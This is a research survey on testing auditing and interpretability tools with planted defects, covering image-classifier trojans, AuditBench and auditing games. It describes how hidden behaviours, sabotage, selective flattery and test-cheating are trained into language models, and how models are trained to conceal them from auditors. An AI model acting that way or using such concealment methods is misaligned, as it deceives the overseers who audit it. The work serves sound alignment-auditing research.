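Tests of interpretability tools also plant defects, but they usually use the share found, *c* ÷ *t*, only to compare tools, not to estimate how many natural defects remain. Comparing tools requires a weaker assumption than making that estimate. Planted defects can be easier to find than natural ones, as long as the tool that is better at finding planted defects is also better at finding natural ones.

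### Trojans in image classifiers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of this kind with human participants. The network was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network and the tools are now old, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still instructive.

The researchers planted 12 trojans, another name for backdoors, by altering a small part of the training data and training the network on it for two more passes. The trojans were of three types:

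| Type of trojan | Example | Training images altered | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into a picture produces "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Style | A picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the scene produces "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31% to 43% |

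Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on one kind of picture. For example, a strawberry pasted into a picture of a red wolf made the network call the wolf a goose. To keep the strawberry from having this effect elsewhere, the researchers also pasted it into pictures of other things and kept their correct labels. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of what was wrong.

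The first test ran 16 heat-map methods, without participants, on pictures that already contained a patch. Each method's score was the correlation between its map and the patch's true location. Most methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures how the output changes, beat it consistently.

Feature-synthesis tools build an image from scratch, adjusting it until the network responds strongly with a chosen label, so they don't need a picture that contains the trigger. If the network has learned to associate forks with the label "cicada", an image optimised for "cicada" may contain something like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested nine of these methods, including two of their own. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images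 from all nine methods together.

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time. They did best with the combined images, though not by a statistically significant margin, and no method revealed the style trojans. Images made to activate single neurons inside the network helped less than images made for the output label. People also did better than CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on the same questions.

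The multiple-choice format provides a baseline without a separate control group, since a person with no images could only guess. But the test is easier than a real audit, because participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list, and the researchers had aimed each tool at the label they knew to be affected. An auditor would have to search 1,000 labels and think of the trigger without a list.

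A follow-up competition asked entrants to identify four more trojans in the same network without a list of possible triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that the organisers kept the triggers secret and accepted guesses reached by any means. All five entries identified the spoon, and two also identified the other three triggers, which were a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Another part of the competition repeated the multiple-choice test. One of those two entries set a new record on it, but style trojans remained hard to find.

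Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean classifier. One listed the concepts that only the trojaned network was sensitive to. The engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' hospital-tag example had no defect-free model for comparison. A company auditing its own model may have an earlier version, but it can't be sure that version is clean.

### The steps of an auditing game

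In an auditing game, researchers plant a defect in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the defect is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe each step for AuditBench, a set of 56 language models that each have one hidden behaviour.

The researchers began by choosing 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so an auditor who never mentions Anthropic won't see the behaviour.

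They then trained the behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and also trained it to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. They used two training methods, and the choice of method affected how hard the models were to audit.

Transcript distillation plants the behaviour by training Llama on example conversations. First, a model writes 3,000 situations, including borderline ones in which the behaviour should not appear. For the selective praise, an Anthropic researcher might share a flawed draft in one situation and a student might share one in another. A version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests is instructed to have the behaviour, and it holds a short conversation in each situation. Llama then trains on these 3,000 conversations and on 3,000 ordinary ones, which help it behave normally the rest of the time.

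Synthetic-document fine-tuning plants a behaviour by training a model on descriptions of it. One model writes a fictional account, with about ten key facts, of researchers discovering the behaviour in an AI model called PRISM-4. Another model expands this account into 40,000 documents, and Llama trains on them. When a later prompt identifies Llama as PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe.

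Next, to check that each model had learned its planted behaviour, the researchers ran it through 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out and had another model score the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Without this check, a failed audit could mean either that the auditors had missed the behaviour or that there was nothing to find.

At this stage many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make the audit too easy. To train them not to, the researchers had another model attack them with direct questions, role-play and tricks, sometimes writing the first words of their reply. A classifier identified the replies that admitted the behaviour, and another model rewrote them so that they no longer revealed it.

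One version of this training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate the rewritten replies. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also trains it away from the original confessions. Both include further demonstrations of the behaviour so that the model keeps it while learning to conceal it. On new prompts, models trained with KTO confessed less often than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and models trained on documents confessed more often than those trained on transcripts. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gives the 56 models.

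The concealment is limited to what the model admits. It still behaves as trained, so an auditor can catch it in the act.

Blinding the auditor means withholding the behaviour and anything that hints at it. The people who prepare the auditor's tools can also unintentionally reveal the answer. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who knows that one test model sabotages the training of its successor. While improving an automated auditor, the researcher may write instructions that steer it towards that hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning their tools only on models with six of the 14 behaviours, although their overall results cover all 14.

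Every auditor also needs the same budget, or a difference in success could come from extra time rather than the tool. In AuditBench, the auditor is a language model. It can chat with the target, has at most one other kind of tool, and must stop investigating once it has written 25,000 tokens.

The auditor then makes ten guesses, and a judge model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous because wrong guesses are not penalised. A success rate of 50% means that the right idea was on the list in half of the audits, which is weak evidence of how far to trust any one guess. The scoring is strict in another way, because an auditor gets no credit for correctly reporting one of the odd behaviours Llama had before the researchers changed it.

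### Four human teams

In the best-known auditing game with human auditors, held in 2025, four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. According to Marks, who helped design the game, the objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model could state its objective but had been trained to keep it secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it.

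Three out of four sounds like a high success rate, but it says little about how often other teams would succeed. Let *p* be the chance that a team of this kind finds the objective, and suppose the teams work independently. An exact 95% confidence interval leaves out the values of *p* that would make the result too surprising in either direction. At the lower limit, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

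4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.194

At the upper limit, three or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.994

The result is therefore compatible with any success rate from about 19% to 99%. It shows that people can sometimes uncover an objective a model has learned to hide, but a single success would have been enough to show this.

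Four teams are also too few to compare tools. Suppose three teams have a tool, the fourth does not, and only the fourth fails. Even if the tool made no difference, a single failure would fall on the team without it one time in four. Narrowing the interval around the 75% success rate to about ten percentage points either side would take around 70 teams. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic says that recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. It adds that auditors vary in skill, which would make a comparison between small groups even less reliable.

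### Detection rates, false alarms and spoiled auditors

Because researchers know which defects they planted, they can measure what auditors miss. Marks contrasts this with an audit of an ordinary model, where researchers can check whether each reported problem is real but don't know which problems the auditors missed.

Estimating a detection rate requires many defects as well as many auditors. If 100 teams audited a single model and 75 succeeded, the confidence interval would shrink to roughly 65% to 83%, but only for that defect, and the same teams might all miss the next one. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, commented on Marks's post that an auditing method will often score close to 0% or close to 100% on any one model with a planted defect. If so, testing a tool a hundred times on one model reveals little more than testing it a few times, and researchers should test it on more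 models instead.

A tool's overall success rate also depends on the mix of planted defects. A tool that revealed every patch and natural-feature trojan but no style trojans would find 8 of the 12 in Casper and colleagues' set, or 67%. If they had planted eight style trojans instead of four, the same tool would have found 50%. Because a single average can mislead, it is safer to report results for each type of defect.

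Marks estimates that building the defective model for the human-team game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, about 30% of which probably went into setting up and testing synthetic-document training. By August 2025 Marks thought a similar model would take 1.5 to 3 months. AuditBench's largely automated methods have since made it practical to produce dozens, though models built from the same few recipes may share the same weaknesses.

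To measure false alarms, researchers also need models with no planted defect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They mixed these with two benign versions as controls and gave a human auditor, working with an automated one, two hours to tell which were which.

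The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The benign models did not look entirely innocent, since one of them had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. With so few models, the error rates remain very uncertain. By the exact method used earlier, detecting all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on the two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

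The choice of controls can also make a game too easy. All five models had received extra training and misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, whatever their attitude to the company. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the controls had been ordinary released models, auditors could have identified the saboteurs from their general misbehaviour alone. A good control therefore goes through similar training without acquiring the defect.

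A person also can't audit the same model again with a different tool once they have learned the answer, since, as Marks argues, nearly all the work in an audit is forming the right hypothesis and testing it afterwards is fairly easy. Parnin and Orso avoided this problem by giving each participant two programs. An auditing game can similarly give each person two or more models with planted defects, using each model once, but differences in difficulty between the models add noise. An automated auditor can start every attempt from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, which is one reason researchers began to use language models in place of people.

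## Measuring how much a tool helps an automated auditor

An automated auditor, or investigator agent, is a language model that is given instructions and a set of tools. It repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step until its budget runs out, then writes a diagnosis of what is wrong with the target model. Because each run starts afresh, researchers can measure a tool's uplift by running the same auditing game many times with the tool and many times without it, and can repeat the whole experiment if they find a mistake in it.

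### Agents in the human teams' game

Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent audited the same model as the four human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

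The pooled runs probably contained the right answer more often than that. At 13% per run, even five runs would include at least one success about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), so the outer loop probably missed some correct findings. An agent's report can also mix a correct finding with a wild extrapolation. In a sample investigation that Anthropic published, the agent traced the model's behaviour to fabricated studies in its training data and counted more than 630 references to them. The researchers had planted documents about a single fictional paper on reward models, but the agent concluded that the fabrication covered "virtually all areas of human knowledge".

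Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the planted documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way of searching the training data, which the agents could already do directly with semantic search.

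The researchers used the only game of this kind both to develop the agent and to measure its success. Marks lists more test models among the most important next steps, and AuditBench later supplied 56 of them.

### What AuditBench compared

Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the auditor. In the baseline condition, it could only chat with the target, which included setting the target's general instructions and holding multi-turn conversations. In each of twelve other conditions, it could also use one kind of tool. They ran 16 audits of each of the 56 models in each of the 13 conditions, for a total of 11,648 audits, and the auditor made ten guesses in each audit.

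Four of the tools were black-box:

- Prefilling lets the auditor write the first words of the target's reply.
- User sampling has the target write the user's message instead of its own reply.
- Text completion has the target continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation.
- Petri is a separate automated auditor that had already tested each target on 106 scenarios, and the main auditor could read its 50 most worrying transcripts or their summaries.

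User sampling and text completion can reveal knowledge that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. These two tools and prefilling also had "scaffolded" versions, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The auditor can add a hint about what to look for.

The five white-box tools were the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two steering vectors. One vector pushed the target towards honesty, and the other towards the way it responds when someone has written a confessional opening to its reply.

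| Auditor's tools | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The best tool, scaffolded text completion, added 22.5 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain came from one half of the benchmark. On models trained on synthetic documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder concealment training (supervised fine-tuning) and 82.6% after the stricter kind (KTO). Its overall average was 58.0%, so its success rate on models trained on transcripts must have been about 31%. Text completion suits document-trained models because it prompts them to write the kind of text they were trained on, and that text describes the behaviour.

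#### White-box tools

The effect of the white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had made the target:

| Planting method | Concealment training | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point; both rates were about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower than chat alone |
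| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower than chat alone |

The four groups are the same size, and the average effect across all of them is within half a point of zero. Honesty steering pulls that average down because the auditor did 13 points worse with it overall, so the other four tools must have added about three points on average. Activation oracles and the steering vector based on confessional openings did best, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model.

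The losses on the KTO models are weak evidence that white-box tools do harm. The chat-only rate for each of these groups rests on 224 runs, so chance could move it by up to about six points either way, and honesty steering probably accounts for much of the loss. The evidence that the tools failed to help is stronger. Their failure is surprising because the concealment training only changed what the models would admit, and a tool that reads activations doesn't depend on admissions. Black-box tools also did badly on the hardest models. On models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, nine of the twelve tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

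In individual cases a tool made a large difference. One behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version of the model trained on documents with the milder concealment, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better, with activation oracles leading to 14 successes and two of the scaffolded tools to 15 each.

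No white-box tool helped with the model that praises only Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the auditor found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the milder concealment. When the target had to write user messages, it wrote some in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed up by comparing how the target treated people from different laboratories.

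The design of the white-box tools may explain some of their failures. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and activation oracle tools accepted no input from the auditor and returned results for the same 50 general prompts every time. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the activations might contain no trace of the selective praise. An auditor that could apply these tools to conversations it chose might do better, so the results reflect how the researchers implemented each method as well as the method itself.

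#### A fault in the test models

In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues put the success rate for chat alone at about 37%. For a later version of the paper, they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour that they had not planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the target continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Nearly all the affected models had been trained with KTO. On average, 11.2% of the examples in the KTO training data had a user message in place of the assistant's reply.

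The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. They could not have rerun the experiments with human auditors who had learned the answers. The scaffolded tools did best both before and after the correction.

### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a judge scores a tool's output highly but the output doesn't improve the auditor's success rate. They offer three explanations for the gap. Developers using ranked lists of suspicious code had similar difficulties.

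One explanation is that the auditor doesn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never called it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but with the plain version the auditor found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When the auditor could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

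Developers also neglected their tools, and several of Parnin and Orso's participants gave up on the ranked list after seeing wrong entries. An auditor that never calls text completion has not seen it fail, so clearer instructions might help the auditor more than they would have helped the developers.

A tool can also distract the auditor from a better approach. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor identified the model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. When the auditor read Petri's summaries, it sent the target about a third as many test messages. In half of these runs, it sent messages about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors with chat alone almost never considered.

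Honesty steering distracted the auditor in a different way. Steered models often admit to misalignment that they don't have, and the auditor noticed the contrast with their normal replies and investigated the false confession. On the models that were easiest to audit, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11. Xie and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in programmers using fault localization.

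Finally, the auditor may see the right evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers, and presents it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another model gets far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

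The auditor lacked perfect bug understanding, as did the participants in Parnin and Orso's study who clicked on the faulty statement and kept searching. Its task was harder than theirs because a developer with a failing test at least knows what the failure looks like.

#### Separating the tool from the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues based these explanations on examples and counts from the transcripts, not on experiments that isolate each cause. Scaffolding comes closest to an experiment on under-use because it writes varied prompts for the auditor. Success rates rose sharply with scaffolding, but it also supplies more data. The auditor's budget covers only what it writes itself, so a request that runs 100 prompts can use as little of the budget as one that runs a single prompt. Some of the improvement may come from the extra samples, in which case any method of collecting them would have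 produced it.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an audit in which each request to a white-box tool uses up two of the auditor's turns. The auditor, an open model called gemma-4-31b, investigated 163 models with a planted bias in a clinical setting. The researchers measured how much relevant information each tool's raw output contained and, separately, how well the auditor did with the tool. With both measurements, they can tell whether an audit failed because the evidence was missing or because the auditor did not use it.

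The raw outputs varied with the quality of the planted model. One white-box tool revealed less of a gender bias in models that kept more of the original model's conversational ability (a correlation of −0.40), but more of a race bias in models that were more accurate on the clinical task (+0.49). A researcher who tests a tool on crudely made models may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well it works, depending on the defect.

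*Pando* (2026) removes the auditor's choice of questions. Researchers train a model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that depends on ten named pieces of information. Every agent sees the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, and some also receive an interpretability tool's output for those inputs. All of them then predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Because the agents don't choose the questions, a tool can't lead them to ask worse ones, and any improvement comes from what its output adds to the answers. However, the test no longer covers the investigation, the stage where many of the AuditBench audits went wrong.

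### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the human teams' game to test their natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in short paragraphs. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of its training used documents about a fictional Oxford paper on the biases of reward models. The paper listed 52 supposed biases, including favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

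The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it was not aware of the paper describing the game. This precaution is necessary once a game is public, because later models may have read the solution. To win, the auditor had to establish that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just notice a habit such as putting chocolate in recipes.

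The natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder were both trained on general text that didn't mention the Oxford paper. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, reports results for auditors without access to the target's training data. They found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs with the natural-language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

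In a typical success, the auditor got the target to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of the reply, some of which referred to known biases of reward models. This autoencoder helped the auditor connect the habits to a single cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help in any condition.

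When the auditor could search all of the training data, the natural-language autoencoder still raised its success rate. When it could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the planted documents, search worked well on its own and the autoencoder was "almost a distraction". Auditors with all of the data did worse than auditors with only the first-stage data. They assumed that the problem had started in the later training and mostly looked there. So uplift depends on what else the auditor has, as it seemed to for developers with and without a stack trace.

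An uplift of at least nine points from a tool that had never seen the planted documents is a stronger result than the earlier success with sparse autoencoders. Still, about seven in eight audits failed even with the tool, and some of the researchers' choices helped it:

- They placed the autoencoder at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on this same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general concept. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
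- They extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought it had undervalued such evidence. Two of them marked 22 reports by hand to calibrate the automated grader and then froze it before applying it to all runs.
- The autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so it inherited whatever the target had learned about the Oxford paper. Its descriptions may partly reflect that inherited knowledge rather than the activation in front of it.

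The inherited knowledge makes the result less informative about how faithfully the tool reads activations. The tool is still as useful to an auditor, since a developer could copy its own model in the same way.

All of these runs also used one target with one hidden objective. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a wider range of tasks, including bringing out knowledge a model has but doesn't state, recognising when a hint has misled it and catching a silent fabrication. Performance on every task improved early in the autoencoder's training, but long training could make it worse on some of the auditing tasks. Since this training rewards reconstruction, a developer who kept training to raise the reconstruction score could end up with a worse auditing tool.

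### Do agents predict what helps people?

Marks argues that alignment auditing should adopt agent performance as its measure of progress. Researchers' job would be to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of test models. For example, a new way of comparing two models would count as working if it helped an agent discover what changed between them. In a comment on the proposal, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. Marks replied that solving a problem no one else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

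They disagree about what should guide research. A tool could score well on Marks's measure without helping a human auditor, so whether results from agents carry over to people is a separate question.

Automated auditors and developers both neglected tools, followed false leads and failed to recognise evidence, which is one reason to expect results from the auditors to apply to people. Sheshadri and colleagues designed their agent to work as a thoughtful human investigator would, and Anthropic reports that some of its own agent's failures resembled those of human auditors. A tool that overwhelms an agent with irrelevant output will probably overwhelm a person too.

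But Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes fail in ways a human wouldn't, for example by losing track of where they are in a long investigation. It concludes that this makes them weaker stand-ins for humans and limits what can be inferred about which tools would help people. An agent that forgets its earlier findings might benefit greatly from a tool that summarises the evidence, while a person who takes notes would gain little from it.

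Success rates on the shared game also differ. The lower confidence limit for the human teams, about 19%, is above the agent's 13% for single runs. The comparison is rough because several people worked together on each team. But if people do better than agents without the tool, it has less room to help them, so the same tool could show a large uplift for agents and a small one for experts.

Reading speed could also matter. A large request to a scaffolded AuditBench tool returns 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, or up to roughly 9,500 words excluding the prompts. A person would need more than half an hour to read that much. The natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 200-token reply would take about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. An agent can read all of this in a single run. But people can use pictures and layouts,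 as developers did with GZoltar's interactive diagrams, and an agent receiving plain text can't see these.

Language models also took part in almost every stage of these experiments. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor, wrote the prompts for the scaffolded tools, and filtered the sparse autoencoder's features for relevance and coherence. A tool developed this way may suit that model in particular. Earlier stand-ins for people, such as CLIP in the trojan test and Enlighten's simulated user, predicted human performance only imperfectly.

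An agent's failure with a tool is weaker evidence about people if the agent failed because it used the tool too little, since a person can learn a tool over several audits while the agent starts afresh each time. Success is also weaker evidence if it depended on the agent reading more than a person could. A direct test would give people and agents the same tools on the same models and check whether the tools rank in the same order of usefulness for both. The 2025 game comes closest to this, but only four human teams played it.

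If agents are going to do the audits, this uncertainty matters less, because the tool's benefit to agents is then what we want to measure. Anthropic already uses its agents to audit new Claude models, though people remain involved. Its red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours but produced many possibly worrying transcripts that a human then had to review. A tool could help a mixed pair, like the person and the automated auditor in the test by Treutlein and colleagues, by improving the agent's search or by making its findings easier for the person to check. A test with agents alone would miss the second benefit.

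### Stronger auditors

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model at the time of the AuditBench experiments, and much stronger models are now available. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. Under-use looks like the easiest problem for a stronger agent to overcome, since it could write 100 varied prompts without help. It might also be better at guessing from a feature about programming contests that the audited model cheats on tests.

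A better auditor may not get more uplift from its tools, because it would also do better with chat alone. Haiku's success rate was 35.5% with chat and 58% with the best scaffolded tool, an uplift of 22.5 points. If a stronger model reached 60% with chat and 70% with the tool, its uplift would be only 10 points, even though it would be using the tool more effectively than Haiku did.

The evidence so far is discouraging for tools that read activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on a different task, predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It found no uplift with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night tuning the prompts. A stronger auditor also can't use evidence that a tool doesn't provide. In the natural-language autoencoder experiment, Claude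 Sonnet 4.6 did not reliably benefit from the sparse autoencoder, which revealed the chocolate but not the reward-model bias behind it.

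## Whether results on planted defects carry over to natural ones

Comparing tools on planted defects assumes that the better tool will also be better at finding natural ones. *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption for fault localization and found it false.

### Artificial and real program faults

Researchers had compared dozens of ranking techniques, mostly on artificial faults, which are small changes that a program or a person makes to working code. Pearson and colleagues then tested ten published claims that one technique beats another, checking each claim on both artificial and real faults.

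The real faults came from Defects4J, a collection of 395 bugs from six open-source Java projects, each with the faulty program and the developers' fixed version. To make comparable artificial faults, the researchers took the fixed version and altered the statements the developers had repaired, for example by turning a plus sign into a minus. They kept a real fault only if it had at least one artificial counterpart that the project's own tests could detect. After they dropped the faults that took too long to analyse, 323 real faults and 3,242 artificial ones remained.

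Five of the seven techniques were spectrum-based, including Tarantula and Ochiai. The other two, Metallaxis and MUSE, are mutation-based. They make small changes to each statement, rerun the tests, and give a high score to a statement if changing it affects the failing tests more than the passing ones. The table shows each technique's average inspection score, where lower is better, with its rank in brackets:

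| Technique | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.49% (1) | 7.53% (6) |
| Op2 | 5.33% (2) | 4.76% (5) |
| DStar | 5.44% (3) | 4.04% (1) |
| Ochiai | 5.48% (4) | 4.05% (2) |
| Barinel | 5.96% (5) | 4.16% (3) |
| Tarantula | 6.02% (6) | 4.29% (4) |
| MUSE | 7.87% (7) | 20.61% (7) |

On artificial faults, the results agreed with seven of the ten published claims, although most of the differences were very small. On real faults, none held. Four were reversed, and the other six comparisons showed no significant difference. The smaller number of real faults does not explain this. When the researchers averaged the results for the artificial faults belonging to each real one, which left 323 of each, the differences on artificial faults remained significant. The rankings on artificial faults also disagreed with those on real faults confined to a single line, which ought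 to resemble artificial faults most closely.

The way the researchers made the artificial faults gave the mutation-based techniques an advantage. If an artificial fault changed `a + b` to `a - b`, one more small change reverses it. When a mutation-based technique tries that change, every failing test passes, so the technique moves the statement to the top of the list. Almost no real fault can be undone by a single change of this kind. About 10% of the real faults also involved a statement that these techniques cannot alter, such as a `return` that the compiler requires, and such statements go to the bottom of the list.

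Whether Metallaxis does badly on real faults depends on how its results are averaged. Pearson and colleagues also ranked the seven techniques on each fault and averaged the ranks, and by this measure Metallaxis came first on real faults. It was usually slightly better than the others but sometimes much worse, and those failures dominate its average score. MUSE did badly even by average rank, falling from first on artificial faults to last on real ones. The five spectrum-based techniques hardly differed on real faults, so earlier comparisons on artificial faults had ranked them by differences that barely matter for real ones.

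All of these figures are proxy scores, so the study cannot show whether developers using the tools would have been misled in the same way. It does show that a test can favour a tool when the defects are planted in a way that resembles how the tool searches for them. This can also happen with language models.

### Traces of narrow training

Most planted defects in earlier experiments came from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on data about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this training changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to that subject.

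They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 random passages and compared the activations at each of the first five tokens:

average difference = average of (*h* in the fine-tuned model − *h* in the original model)

They converted this difference into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records the tokens the model then predicts. They also used the difference as a steering vector while the model answered ordinary requests.

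One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The top tokens for its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee". Another model had been trained on documents containing false facts about baking. Its top tokens included "Culinary", and it responded to the same request with text about cakes.

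The researchers then gave this evidence to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With the evidence and up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On details, the agent with the evidence got a high grade for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

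Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Because every training example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning documents worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. The result for the third was inconclusive because its activations had changed so much that almost any replacement disrupted it.

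A defect that arises during broad training would probably leave a weaker trace. When Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found little or no trace. Training that adapts a model to a professional field left a weaker trace that was still partly readable. The agent's 91% may therefore reflect how narrow the training was more than how well the tools expose defects.

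One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so the trace may have weakened partly because the defect itself was weaker.

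### One behaviour planted in several ways

Separating how readable a defect is from how strong it is requires models that show the same behaviour equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such models from two small open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion weights each. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour. The behaviours here were harmless: some models treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food whenever food came up, and some mentioned submarines in any military discussion.

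The researchers used seven training methods. Six added the behaviour to a finished model, using example conversations, synthetic documents or direct preference optimization (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains a model to favour one reply over another in each pair it is shown. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with part of the data changed to fit the behaviour. This method is closer to how a flaw in a company's training data might produce a natural defect.

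For each model, the researchers measured

expression rate = replies that show the behaviour ÷ replies to prompts meant to trigger it

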